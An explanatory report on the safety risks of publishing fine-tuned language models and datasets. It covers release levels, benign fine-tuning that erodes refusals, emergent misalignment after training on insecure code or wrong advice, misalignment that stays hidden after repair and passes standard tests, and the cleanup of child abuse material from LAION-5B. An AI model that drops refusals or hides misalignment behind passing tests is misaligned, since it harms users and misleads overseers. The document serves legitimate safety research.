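# Publishing fine-tuned language models and datasets that carry safety risks

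## What researchers publish and how they can publish it

A large language model is a program that continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time. Its output depends on its weights, a set of numbers (often billions of them) that its developers set by training. They run the model on a vast number of examples and adjust the weights slightly each time to improve the output. Few research groups can afford to train a model from scratch, so most take one that somebody else has trained, train it further for their own purpose, and publish the result, often with the data they used. The published model may produce unsafe content or make it easier for someone else to produce it, so the researchers have to decide beforehand how much to release and to whom.

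Such work starts from an existing model, called the base model. It may be a raw text predictor or a finished assistant that has already had safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful outputs. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset to change what the model does. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, customising a model typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one. Safety training and fine-tuning change the same numbers in the model, so later fine-tuning can alter the trained refusals.

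During training, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Most projects publish only the last or the best checkpoint, though Ai2, an American non-profit institute, also publishes its models' intermediate checkpoints so that others can study how the models developed. Two checkpoints from the same run can behave differently, so the results of a safety test on one may not hold for the other.

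An adapter is a small file of weight changes that a recipient applies to a base model. The usual recipe, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix W of the base model alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are only 16 wide, together they hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many. An adapter therefore takes little compute to train and is quick to share. It is useless without the base model, but anyone who has the base model can combine the two in moments to get the full fine-tuned model. Where the base model is freely available, publishing an adapter carries about the same safety risk as publishing the full model.

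### What a project can hand over

Full weights let recipients do the most. They can run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it again, combine it with other models and pass copies on, without anyone else screening the requests or answers. Weights that anyone may download, run and modify are open weights, whatever the licence says. The files are not especially large. In *modelDNA*, which describes a tool for tracing models' ancestry, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) put the download for a model with seven billion weights at roughly 15 gigabytes. A compressed copy of one such model took 4.4 gigabytes.

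Outside auditors can read published training data, but anyone who has it can also repeat the fine-tuning on another base model. Data can therefore stay useful longer than weights, since it can be used on stronger base models released later. Many publishers now withhold their training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets.

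A project may also publish text that its model has generated, from a few examples in an appendix to a large file of transcripts. Another team can use a large enough file as a training dataset, even if the researchers published it as evidence for their findings. In 2023, Stanford's Alpaca project trained a model on text from an OpenAI model.

Publishing the code (the training scripts and settings) saves recipients from having to reconstruct the procedure. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, groups code with the technical paper and the training records as "components for replication", and rates them a high risk for misuse because people can adapt them to harmful ends. This rating probably fits large base models better than ordinary fine-tuning, where the software is standard and the data is scarce.

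A hosted demo lets people type in requests and read the answers while the model stays on a server run by the publisher or a hosting company. Hugging Face's format for this is the Space, and *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.06 million Spaces in February 2026. A publisher who keeps the weights private can filter requests and switch the demo off. Meta withdrew the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after critics pointed to risks such as disinformation.

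Researchers can also publish only the paper, without the model or dataset. Readers still learn that something works and usually how to attempt it, so the protection depends on how hard the model or dataset is to rebuild. If the base model is public and the method fits in a paragraph, withholding the weights may only delay a capable reader.

### Release as a gradient

Solaiman's paper describes six levels of release instead of the usual two, open and closed. The levels are based on how developers released generative AI systems between 2018 and 2022.

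| Level | What outsiders get | Solaiman's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from the user's own software, sometimes fine-tuning, still on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
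| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, so API access means using a model through its provider's servers without receiving the weights. At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, the developer also chooses whether to admit everyone or only people who pass some check. Solaiman considers these checks unreliable for downloads, since a recipient can send the file to a colleague, but still worth having as a barrier.

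Further down the table, outsiders can audit and study more, and the publisher can control less. Solaiman weighs the danger of misuse against the danger of concentrating power in the few companies able to build large systems. This two-sided view is now common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that releasing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping other models closed might hinder open science or concentrate power.

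The six levels do not quite form a single scale. Staged release is a schedule that ends at one of the other levels, sometimes earlier than planned. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A project can also release each component at a different level, for example by publishing the paper, hosting a demo on a server, sharing the weights only with vetted researchers and withholding the data. NTIA describes such layered arrangements.

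Solaiman's survey of releases also leaves out fine-tuned models, whose developers have fewer options than the table suggests. A researcher who fine-tuned a model through its provider's API never has the weights, so they cannot publish them. A researcher who started from open weights can keep the fine-tuned model private, but anyone else can still try the same fine-tuning on the same base model.

Releasing a model also doesn't determine who can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between whether a component is available and whether people can use it in practice, which depends on hardware, cost, technical skill and how well the component suits the task. They estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight data-centre processors costing $200,000 or more. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion weights could run on a personal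 computer. With a simple chat interface, people with no technical training can use it too, including malicious ones. A small fine-tuned model may therefore reach more people than a very large one.

### Two million models and their descendants

According to *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*, a market analysis by theCUBE Research, the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, and the number of datasets grew from 711,000 to one million. These counts include models for images, speech and other tasks as well as language.

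Many of the models on Hugging Face are derived from other models. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on the site on 3 February 2026 and found a usable link to a parent model for 750,495 of them, about 29%. After removing faulty links, the study counted 243,502 fine-tuned models and 270,177 adapters. It also counted 124,908 quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model runs on a smaller machine, and 14,455 merges, which combine the weights of several models without further training.

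The true share is almost certainly higher than 29%. Uploaders don't have to name a model's parent, and nobody verifies the parent they name. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that more than 60% of models on the site list no parent. Some of those models are originals, so the upper limit is unknown.

The links form family trees. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. In one example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, nearly all through two of its eighteen direct children. Some lines in the data run to almost forty generations. A child's model card, which should state the model's origin, intended uses, test results and limits, is on average about half as long as its parent's.

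Most fine-tuned models are built on a few model families. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 leading open language models. By February 2026, 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations of these models were built on Alibaba's Qwen models. Constellation Research, citing Hugging Face's figures, reports 151,448 Qwen derivatives in total, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. A weakness in one popular base model can therefore appear in many models built on it. Longpre and colleagues also describe a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, quantize and repackage other people's models, so users may get a research checkpoint from someone its creators have never heard of.

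Most models get few downloads. Of the 1.88 million that Longpre and colleagues started from, more than half had fewer than 200 downloads, while 2,875 popular ones accounted for almost half of all downloads. An author cannot know in advance whether a checkpoint will become popular.

### No recall, and no view of the use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, states: "Sharing model weights is irreversible". The publisher can delete the download page, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it and post it again. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which no single party can withdraw a file.

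When an API provider repairs a model, every user gets the repaired version, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a corrected open model helps only the downstream developers who adopt it.

NTIA suggests that legal takedown requests work better for large, heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Most research fine-tunes are small, so takedown requests help less with them. Deleting a checkpoint that nobody has downloaded effectively removes it, but it would be unwise to rely on this, because Hugging Face (2026) reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release. That is probably before most problems are found.

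The publisher also cannot see what people do with the weights. An API provider can log requests, limit their number and close an account. The publisher of open weights has only a download count, which is unreliable and would not show what users were doing even if it were accurate. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so automated software inflates the total, while a company may download a model once and serve all its customers from that copy. According to Longpre and colleagues, one widely used program automatically downloads the small model OPT-125M for its own testing, though hardly anyone uses the model.

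Open weights are valuable partly because the publisher cannot oversee how they are used. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to the developer. Monitoring for misuse would take away some of that privacy.

Because of these two facts, the decision has to be made before most of the evidence is available. NTIA observes that enough proof of harm to justify restricting a model's weights might emerge only after their release, when a restriction does little good for that model. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that people have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models specifically to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards.

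### Who takes part in the decision

The author makes the final decision about releasing a checkpoint, but usually within limits set by others. The base model's licence may restrict what others do with derivatives. If the training data came from a commercial model, the API provider's terms also apply. A conference can ask for an account of the risks or reject the paper, and a regulator may impose duties on whoever places a model on the market.

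The hosting platform decides what it will carry and what access controls it offers. Hugging Face's rules matter a lot because so much passes through it, and its ownership may be about to change. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the chip maker Nvidia had agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. After publication, the platform can still take a page down, though only on its own site, and a regulator can still act against people it can identify. Beyond that, users have to judge for themselves whether to rely on an output that perhaps no one else will ever see.

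## How fine-tuning makes a model less safe

A base model that refuses harmful requests may answer many of them after fine-tuning, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. The people who trained it may not notice, because the model does its new task well and they have no reason to ask it for help with fraud. A publisher therefore cannot assume that the base model's safety record applies to the new checkpoint.

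### Why harmless data weaken refusals

A fine-tuning dataset consists of requests paired with the answers that the model should learn to give. For each pair, the training software works out how probable the desired answer is under the current weights, then adjusts the weights to make it more probable. In symbols, it looks for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

L(Δθ) = −Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

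where uᵢ is a request and aᵢ its desired answer. The sum covers the new dataset and nothing else. If the dataset contains only recipes and summaries, L is the same whether or not the model still refuses to write malware, so nothing in the procedure preserves the refusals.

Fine-tuning can gradually weaken a model's refusals. In a typical instruction dataset, every request gets a direct answer, so each update makes direct answers a little more likely. Because the model uses many of the same weights for harmless and harmful requests, some of that change also affects requests it used to refuse. It can take only a small change to weaken refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer and on a small share of the weights.

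Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when it uses the examples that conflict least with safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models on the examples that conflicted most with safety training, on those that conflicted least, and on a random selection. All three did comparable damage. A common explanation is that the damage comes from a few unusual examples whose updates happen to directly oppose those of safety training. Such examples may be enough to break the refusals, but filtering them out would not have prevented the damage to these models.

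Guo and colleagues propose instead that safety training mostly teaches a model to connect what it already knows to a refusal. The model recognises a harmful request in its middle layers, and the last layers turn that recognition into a refusal. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger. A measure of how sensitive refusals are to small weight changes in the last layer also rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions.

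In the worst case, a model that had refused nearly all harmful requests complied with 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on those 100 examples. Its accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10%, so an ordinary quality check would have missed most of the damage. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the compliance rate without changing the weights, which suggests the model had not forgotten what a harmful request looks like.

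### The evidence from harmless datasets

The finding dates to a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat from its open weights, using popular datasets of everyday instructions. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

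| Model | Harmless dataset | Rate before | Rate after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama models became less safe even though they were fine-tuned with Meta's recommended settings, so careless training does not explain the result. Higher learning rates (larger weight changes per step) and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. The fine-tuned models complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with other harmful requests, so an average across categories can hide a high compliance rate in one of them.

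Removing safety training on purpose is cheap and more thorough than losing it by accident, which is why OpenAI tried worst-case fine-tuning on its gpt-oss models before release and why uncensored models are easy to find. A malicious user who can already get an uncensored model gains little from a research checkpoint that refuses somewhat less than it should, so the marginal risk from malicious use (the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, data and tools already allow) is probably small. People who use the checkpoint in good faith are more exposed. Qi and colleagues give the example of a school chatbot whose makers trust the base model's safety training and never test their own version.

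*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in audio models, where fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That figure is a worst case, because the researchers selected recordings for their proximity to harmful content.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council tested how stable the effect is. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Dolly and on Alpaca separately. They used versions of both datasets without safety-related questions and cut Alpaca to the size of Dolly, 14,624 pairs. They trained each combination of model and dataset for five epochs with each of five random seeds, numbers that fix the software's random choices, such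 as the order of the examples. They saved a checkpoint after every epoch, which produced 100 checkpoints, and a control experiment added 50 more.

Fraser and colleagues tested every checkpoint on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test with ten requests in each of 44 categories, including insults, fake news, terrorism and unqualified medical advice. They ran the test at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word, and at 0.7, where it picks with some randomness. A separate model judged whether each answer gave substantial help with the request.

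Compliance rose substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, and further epochs raised it more or left it high. Qi and colleagues had found that extra epochs did not necessarily make models less safe, so the effect of longer training remains unsettled. A higher temperature increased average compliance for the Llama models but made no visible difference for the Mistral models.

For the control, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but trained Llama-3.2-1B on answers it had written itself. The model lost much less safety. On the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer after one epoch and only a little less safe at the end than at the start. So the mechanics of training, such as compressing the model or using an adapter, can't be the main cause. Fraser and colleagues conclude that new content or a new format drives the loss. But the control doesn't fully isolate that cause,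 because a model already assigns high probability to its own answers. Training on them therefore changes the weights less, and smaller changes alone might explain the difference.

The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral publish as raw text predictors. If the experiments used those versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to follow instructions rather than losing trained refusals.

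A model can comply with a harmful request without producing harmful text. When asked for insults to use on a relative, one fine-tuned Llama model made a harmless remark about the economy, which the judge counted as compliance, while the Mistral model produced a list of abuse. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the answers Mistral gave to hate-speech requests it did not refuse had higher average and maximum toxicity, while Llama's average changed little.

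OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning through the API, although some of the answers it did give were more toxic. According to its log, OpenAI ran a safety evaluation before making the new model available, and Fraser and colleagues suspect it also used safeguards they couldn't see. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on Qi and colleagues' results, had warned that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models close to those of open ones. The GPT-4o-mini result qualifies that warning, because a provider can add safeguards around a customer's model, whereas someone fine-tuning open weights has to add their own.

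### How far to trust one safety score

Suppose a checkpoint complies with 75% of the 440 requests. Treating the requests as a random sample of all such requests, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 440) ≈ 0.021

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 71% to 79%. The margin for the difference between two such scores is nearly 6 points, or somewhat less if both checkpoints faced the same requests.

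This formula leaves out a second source of error, the randomness in training. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four epochs on Dolly. One model answered about 40 more harmful requests than the other, with the same data, settings and test. The scores appear to come from the runs at temperature 0.7, so the gap reflects randomness in both the training and the answers.

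Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a nine-point range suggests a standard deviation of about four points. A single run could therefore land eight points above or below the average. Most of the study's combinations varied less than this one, but a team that trains only once can't tell how much its own combination varies.

How many training seeds a team needs depends on what it wants to claim. If it publishes one checkpoint and reports only how that checkpoint scored, other seeds don't matter, because users will download only that checkpoint. The team still needs several test runs, since the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. When asked for an attack on Asian students, one of Fraser and colleagues' Llama models first rebuked the user, and on another run wrote one. If the team claims that its dataset is safe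 to train on, or that its method protects refusals, it also needs to train with several seeds. A method that appears to cut compliance from 82% to 73% may have had no effect, because the difference could come from the choice of seed.

Repeating the test doesn't remove errors that are the same every time. If the automatic judge was consistently too lenient, for example, all the results would shift together. Its agreement with human raters scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The test was also only in English. One run on one checkpoint can reveal a serious problem, but a run that finds none is weak evidence that none exists.

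### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests, and in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that it can also produce harmful answers to innocent questions. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They gave the name "emergent misalignment" to this effect, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

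The usual test has a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues originally found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions they had picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% rate is the better estimate of how the model behaves on questions of this type.

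Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, one on secure code for the same tasks and one on the same insecure code. In the second model's training data, the requests explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither model became broadly misaligned, which suggested that the misalignment depended more on the apparent intent behind the code than on the code itself.

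The second control has not held up well. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retrained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they wrapped the questions in a similar educational request, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the educational data led to slightly more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0%) than plain insecure code did (1.8 to 5.2%).

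Emergent misalignment has been replicated, and it doesn't depend on training with code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. All the wrong-advice datasets caused broad misalignment, while the matching correct-advice datasets did not. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, so someone who only skims a dataset could miss the more harmful errors.

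How often it happens in open models is less clear. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared the results on 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 datasets, nearly all with a matched harmless control, and tracked eight behaviours such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They report how far each behaviour moved towards its worst possible rate:

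Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a behaviour rises from 10% of answers to 55%, Δ is 0.5. The table gives results from these studies. Only rows with the same measure are comparable.

| Base model | Training data | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Misaligned answers, 8 selected questions | 20% | Betley and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Misaligned answers, 48 questions fixed in advance | 6% | Betley and colleagues |
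| Qwen2.5-14B | Insecure code | Misaligned answers, 8 selected questions | 1.8–5.2% | Nadaf |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | Insecure against secure code | Points lost out of 10, two seeds | 3.06 and 4.42 | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Qwen3-235B | Insecure against secure code | Points lost out of 10, two seeds | 1.02 and 1.21 | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Insecure against secure code | Points lost out of 10, two seeds | 0.99 (not significant) and 2.06 | Schreiber and Goldstein |
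| Ministral-3-14B | 13 datasets | Average Δ | 0.565 | Domingues and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13 datasets | Average Δ | 0.306 | Domingues and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 datasets | Average Δ | 0.236 | Domingues and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-12B | 13 datasets | Average Δ | 0.220 | Domingues and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13 datasets | Average Δ | 0.217 | Domingues and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 13 datasets | Average Δ | 0.197 | Domingues and colleagues |
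| Gemma-4-31B | 13 datasets | Average Δ | 0.079 | Domingues and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13 datasets | Average Δ | 0.001 | Domingues and colleagues |

Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning reduces safety more in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), while Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the correlation comes mainly from models above 200 billion weights, and Domingues and colleagues tested none larger than 70 billion. The studies also used different data. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched from insecure code to reckless medical advice, all 12 of the models they trained became misaligned, including the small ones, so choosing a small base model does not prevent misalignment if the dataset is bad enough.

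Domingues and colleagues suspect that their adapters reached too little of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture to have much effect, so its near-zero result also doesn't prove that it is robust. They used one seed per combination. Ministral lost almost seven points of general ability, so its high score may partly reflect that broader decline.

Their results also show that a publisher who runs only the eight standard questions can miss a safety problem. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18.

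Most research datasets contain no insecure code or reckless advice, so their risk is probably lower, but it isn't zero. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on odd but harmless preferences. They measured misalignment rates of 5.88% after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

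### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues think that the base model has learned many kinds of character from human writing, and that bad training data strengthen the malicious ones. They used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into components, and found one that responds to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models less so. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar components in four open-weight models. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single components, and traced the components to web texts about villains and domination.

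Nadaf adds evidence that the structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the block may have prevented that learning rather than stopped the behaviour from generalising.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that harmful fine-tuning changes a model's whole character. Before the harmful training, they measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the base model's internal representation. Closer prompts produced more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as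 advice, while keeping the same content also cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. If the model's whole character had changed, its behaviour should not depend so much on whether a question resembles the training data.

Li and colleagues make a good case against a single evil character that appears in every context, but the evidence still allows for one that appears only in some. Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results this way. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the instructions asked for them as a Python string. On either view, the worst behaviour is most likely on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, and a general-purpose safety test may contain no such prompts.

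### What reduces the damage

Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data restored only part of the lost safety in an experiment by Qi and colleagues. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca alone raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. When they mixed in harmful requests paired with refusals, the rate was 21.8% with 250 of these examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. These three rates each have a margin of error of about 4 points because the test used only 330 requests, so the experiment can't show whether 500 examples work better than 250. Even the best mix reversed less than half of the increase. Qi and colleagues did not measure whether the extra refusals made the model less useful, for example by teaching it to refuse harmless requests.

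Gentler training has little downside, and Qi and colleagues' results favour a low learning rate and large batches. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA adapters reduced the early loss of refusals, as did ASAM, a training method that favours weights where small changes have little effect. Both helped less as the dataset grew. This is consistent with Fraser and colleagues' experiment, in which compliance rose substantially after training on more than 14,000 pairs, despite the use of LoRA.

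Fraser and colleagues' control hints at another approach, in which the base model rewrites the training answers in its own style before learning from them. The control does not test this fix, because a model that trains on its own answers learns almost nothing new. It is not known whether the benefit would remain if the answers contained new information.

Using an earlier checkpoint may be enough to avoid emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, they could pick a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. This requires a safety test on every saved checkpoint, and finding no significant misalignment does not show that there is none. The approach failed with reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared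 early and no checkpoint met both conditions. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's fine-tuning service provided no suitable checkpoints, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Researchers can also try to repair a finished model. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, as they would expect from their account of a broken link. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with only about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) later gave reasons to doubt such quick recoveries. It describes the same rapid improvement but traces it largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, their models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

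Further training to repair a misaligned model may also hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on a further 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then passed the standard test, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the instructions resembled its old coding tasks, about ten times the rate without that cue. This is a large improvement, but the remaining misalignment could still matter in a model that answers millions of questions, and the publisher would find it only by testing with prompts modelled on the original data.

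Even if a publisher successfully repairs an open-weights model, anyone who fine-tunes it on their own dataset can unintentionally weaken its refusals again. The publisher's test results won't apply to the new version.

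## How a published dataset can cause harm

A publisher learns little about a dataset by testing a checkpoint fine-tuned on it. People can read the dataset or train other models on it, and it may contain private or illegal material, or faults that the publisher cannot see.

### Dangerous or upsetting text

Safety research often produces datasets that pair harmful requests with a model's answers. If an answer contains working instructions for a weapon or a fraud, a reader can use them to harm others without using any model. The danger the dataset adds depends on how easily the reader could have found the same instructions elsewhere.

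Publishers often can't tell whether dangerous instructions in a dataset would work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic paid about 300 crowdworkers to provoke its chatbots into harmful answers, a kind of testing known as red teaming. When workers asked for things like bomb-making instructions or drug recipes, the researchers had no clear way to judge how dangerous the answers were without expertise in weapons and chemistry.

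The text can also distress people who read it. Anthropic surveyed 15 workers who reviewed the conversations, and their average rating of how upset they felt was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. But these reviewers had clear warnings and could skip a conversation after a preview, so their ratings are weak evidence of how upsetting the text would be for someone who opens the file unprepared or belongs to a group it insults.

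### Training a model on the data

Fine-tuning a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers makes it comply with such requests. This hurts the people targeted by what its users then write or do. Ganguli and colleagues point to GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher trained in June 2022 on posts from a toxic message board and later put online. The damage can also extend to subjects that the data never mention, as happened with the insecure-code dataset.

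Some publishers take ordinary instruction data and delete every answer in which the assistant refused. The risk in such a dataset is harder to spot because a search for harmful text may find nothing. If a model trained only to predict text is fine-tuned on what remains, it learns to follow instructions but not to refuse. A model that has already had safety training is likely to lose some of the effect of that training, as happened when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on everyday datasets.

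As with checkpoints that refuse too little, the people most at risk are developers who use such a dataset in good faith and don't notice what is missing. Data that teach specialised technical knowledge are more useful to a malicious user, because removing a model's refusals does not give it new knowledge.

### LAION-5B and the problem of copies

A dataset collected from the web at scale will include material its publisher has never looked at. If that material includes private details or illegal images, publishing it hurts the people it names or shows. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, an image dataset from the non-profit organisation LAION. It held links to more than 5.8 billion images on the public web, with captions, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

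In August 2022, a Hugging Face user flagged an entry that seemed to describe child abuse, and a LAION engineer replied seven months later that the entry was gone, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In a later systematic search, described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) compared hashes (digital fingerprints) of the images with databases of known abuse images, so that nobody on the team had to view them. The search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008.

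LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) stated that European data protection law required the immediate deletion of the illegal material. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press only a day before their release, which delayed its response.

LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had checked the old dataset against 16.2 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, as well as Thiel's own list, and removed 2,236 matching links (LAION, 2024). LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but it covers only images that those organisations already knew about. Thiel's report described its own count as a significant undercount, partly because the hash databases were incomplete. LAION also removed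 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information, although it could confirm this for only some of them.

Even cleaning the dataset was risky, because copies of the old version were still in circulation. 404 Media pointed out that anyone could compare an old copy with a cleaned one and extract a list of links to abuse images. LAION responded by removing far more entries than it had to, so that the illegal links would be hard to pick out among the harmless ones. The milder of its two new versions leaves out about 65 million entries and the stricter one about 176 million. People who hold old copies can delete everything that is missing from the new version, but LAION cannot make them do it. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are hard to clean or stop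 when no central authority hosts the data. Thiel came to think that sites should stop offering the LAION datasets for download altogether.

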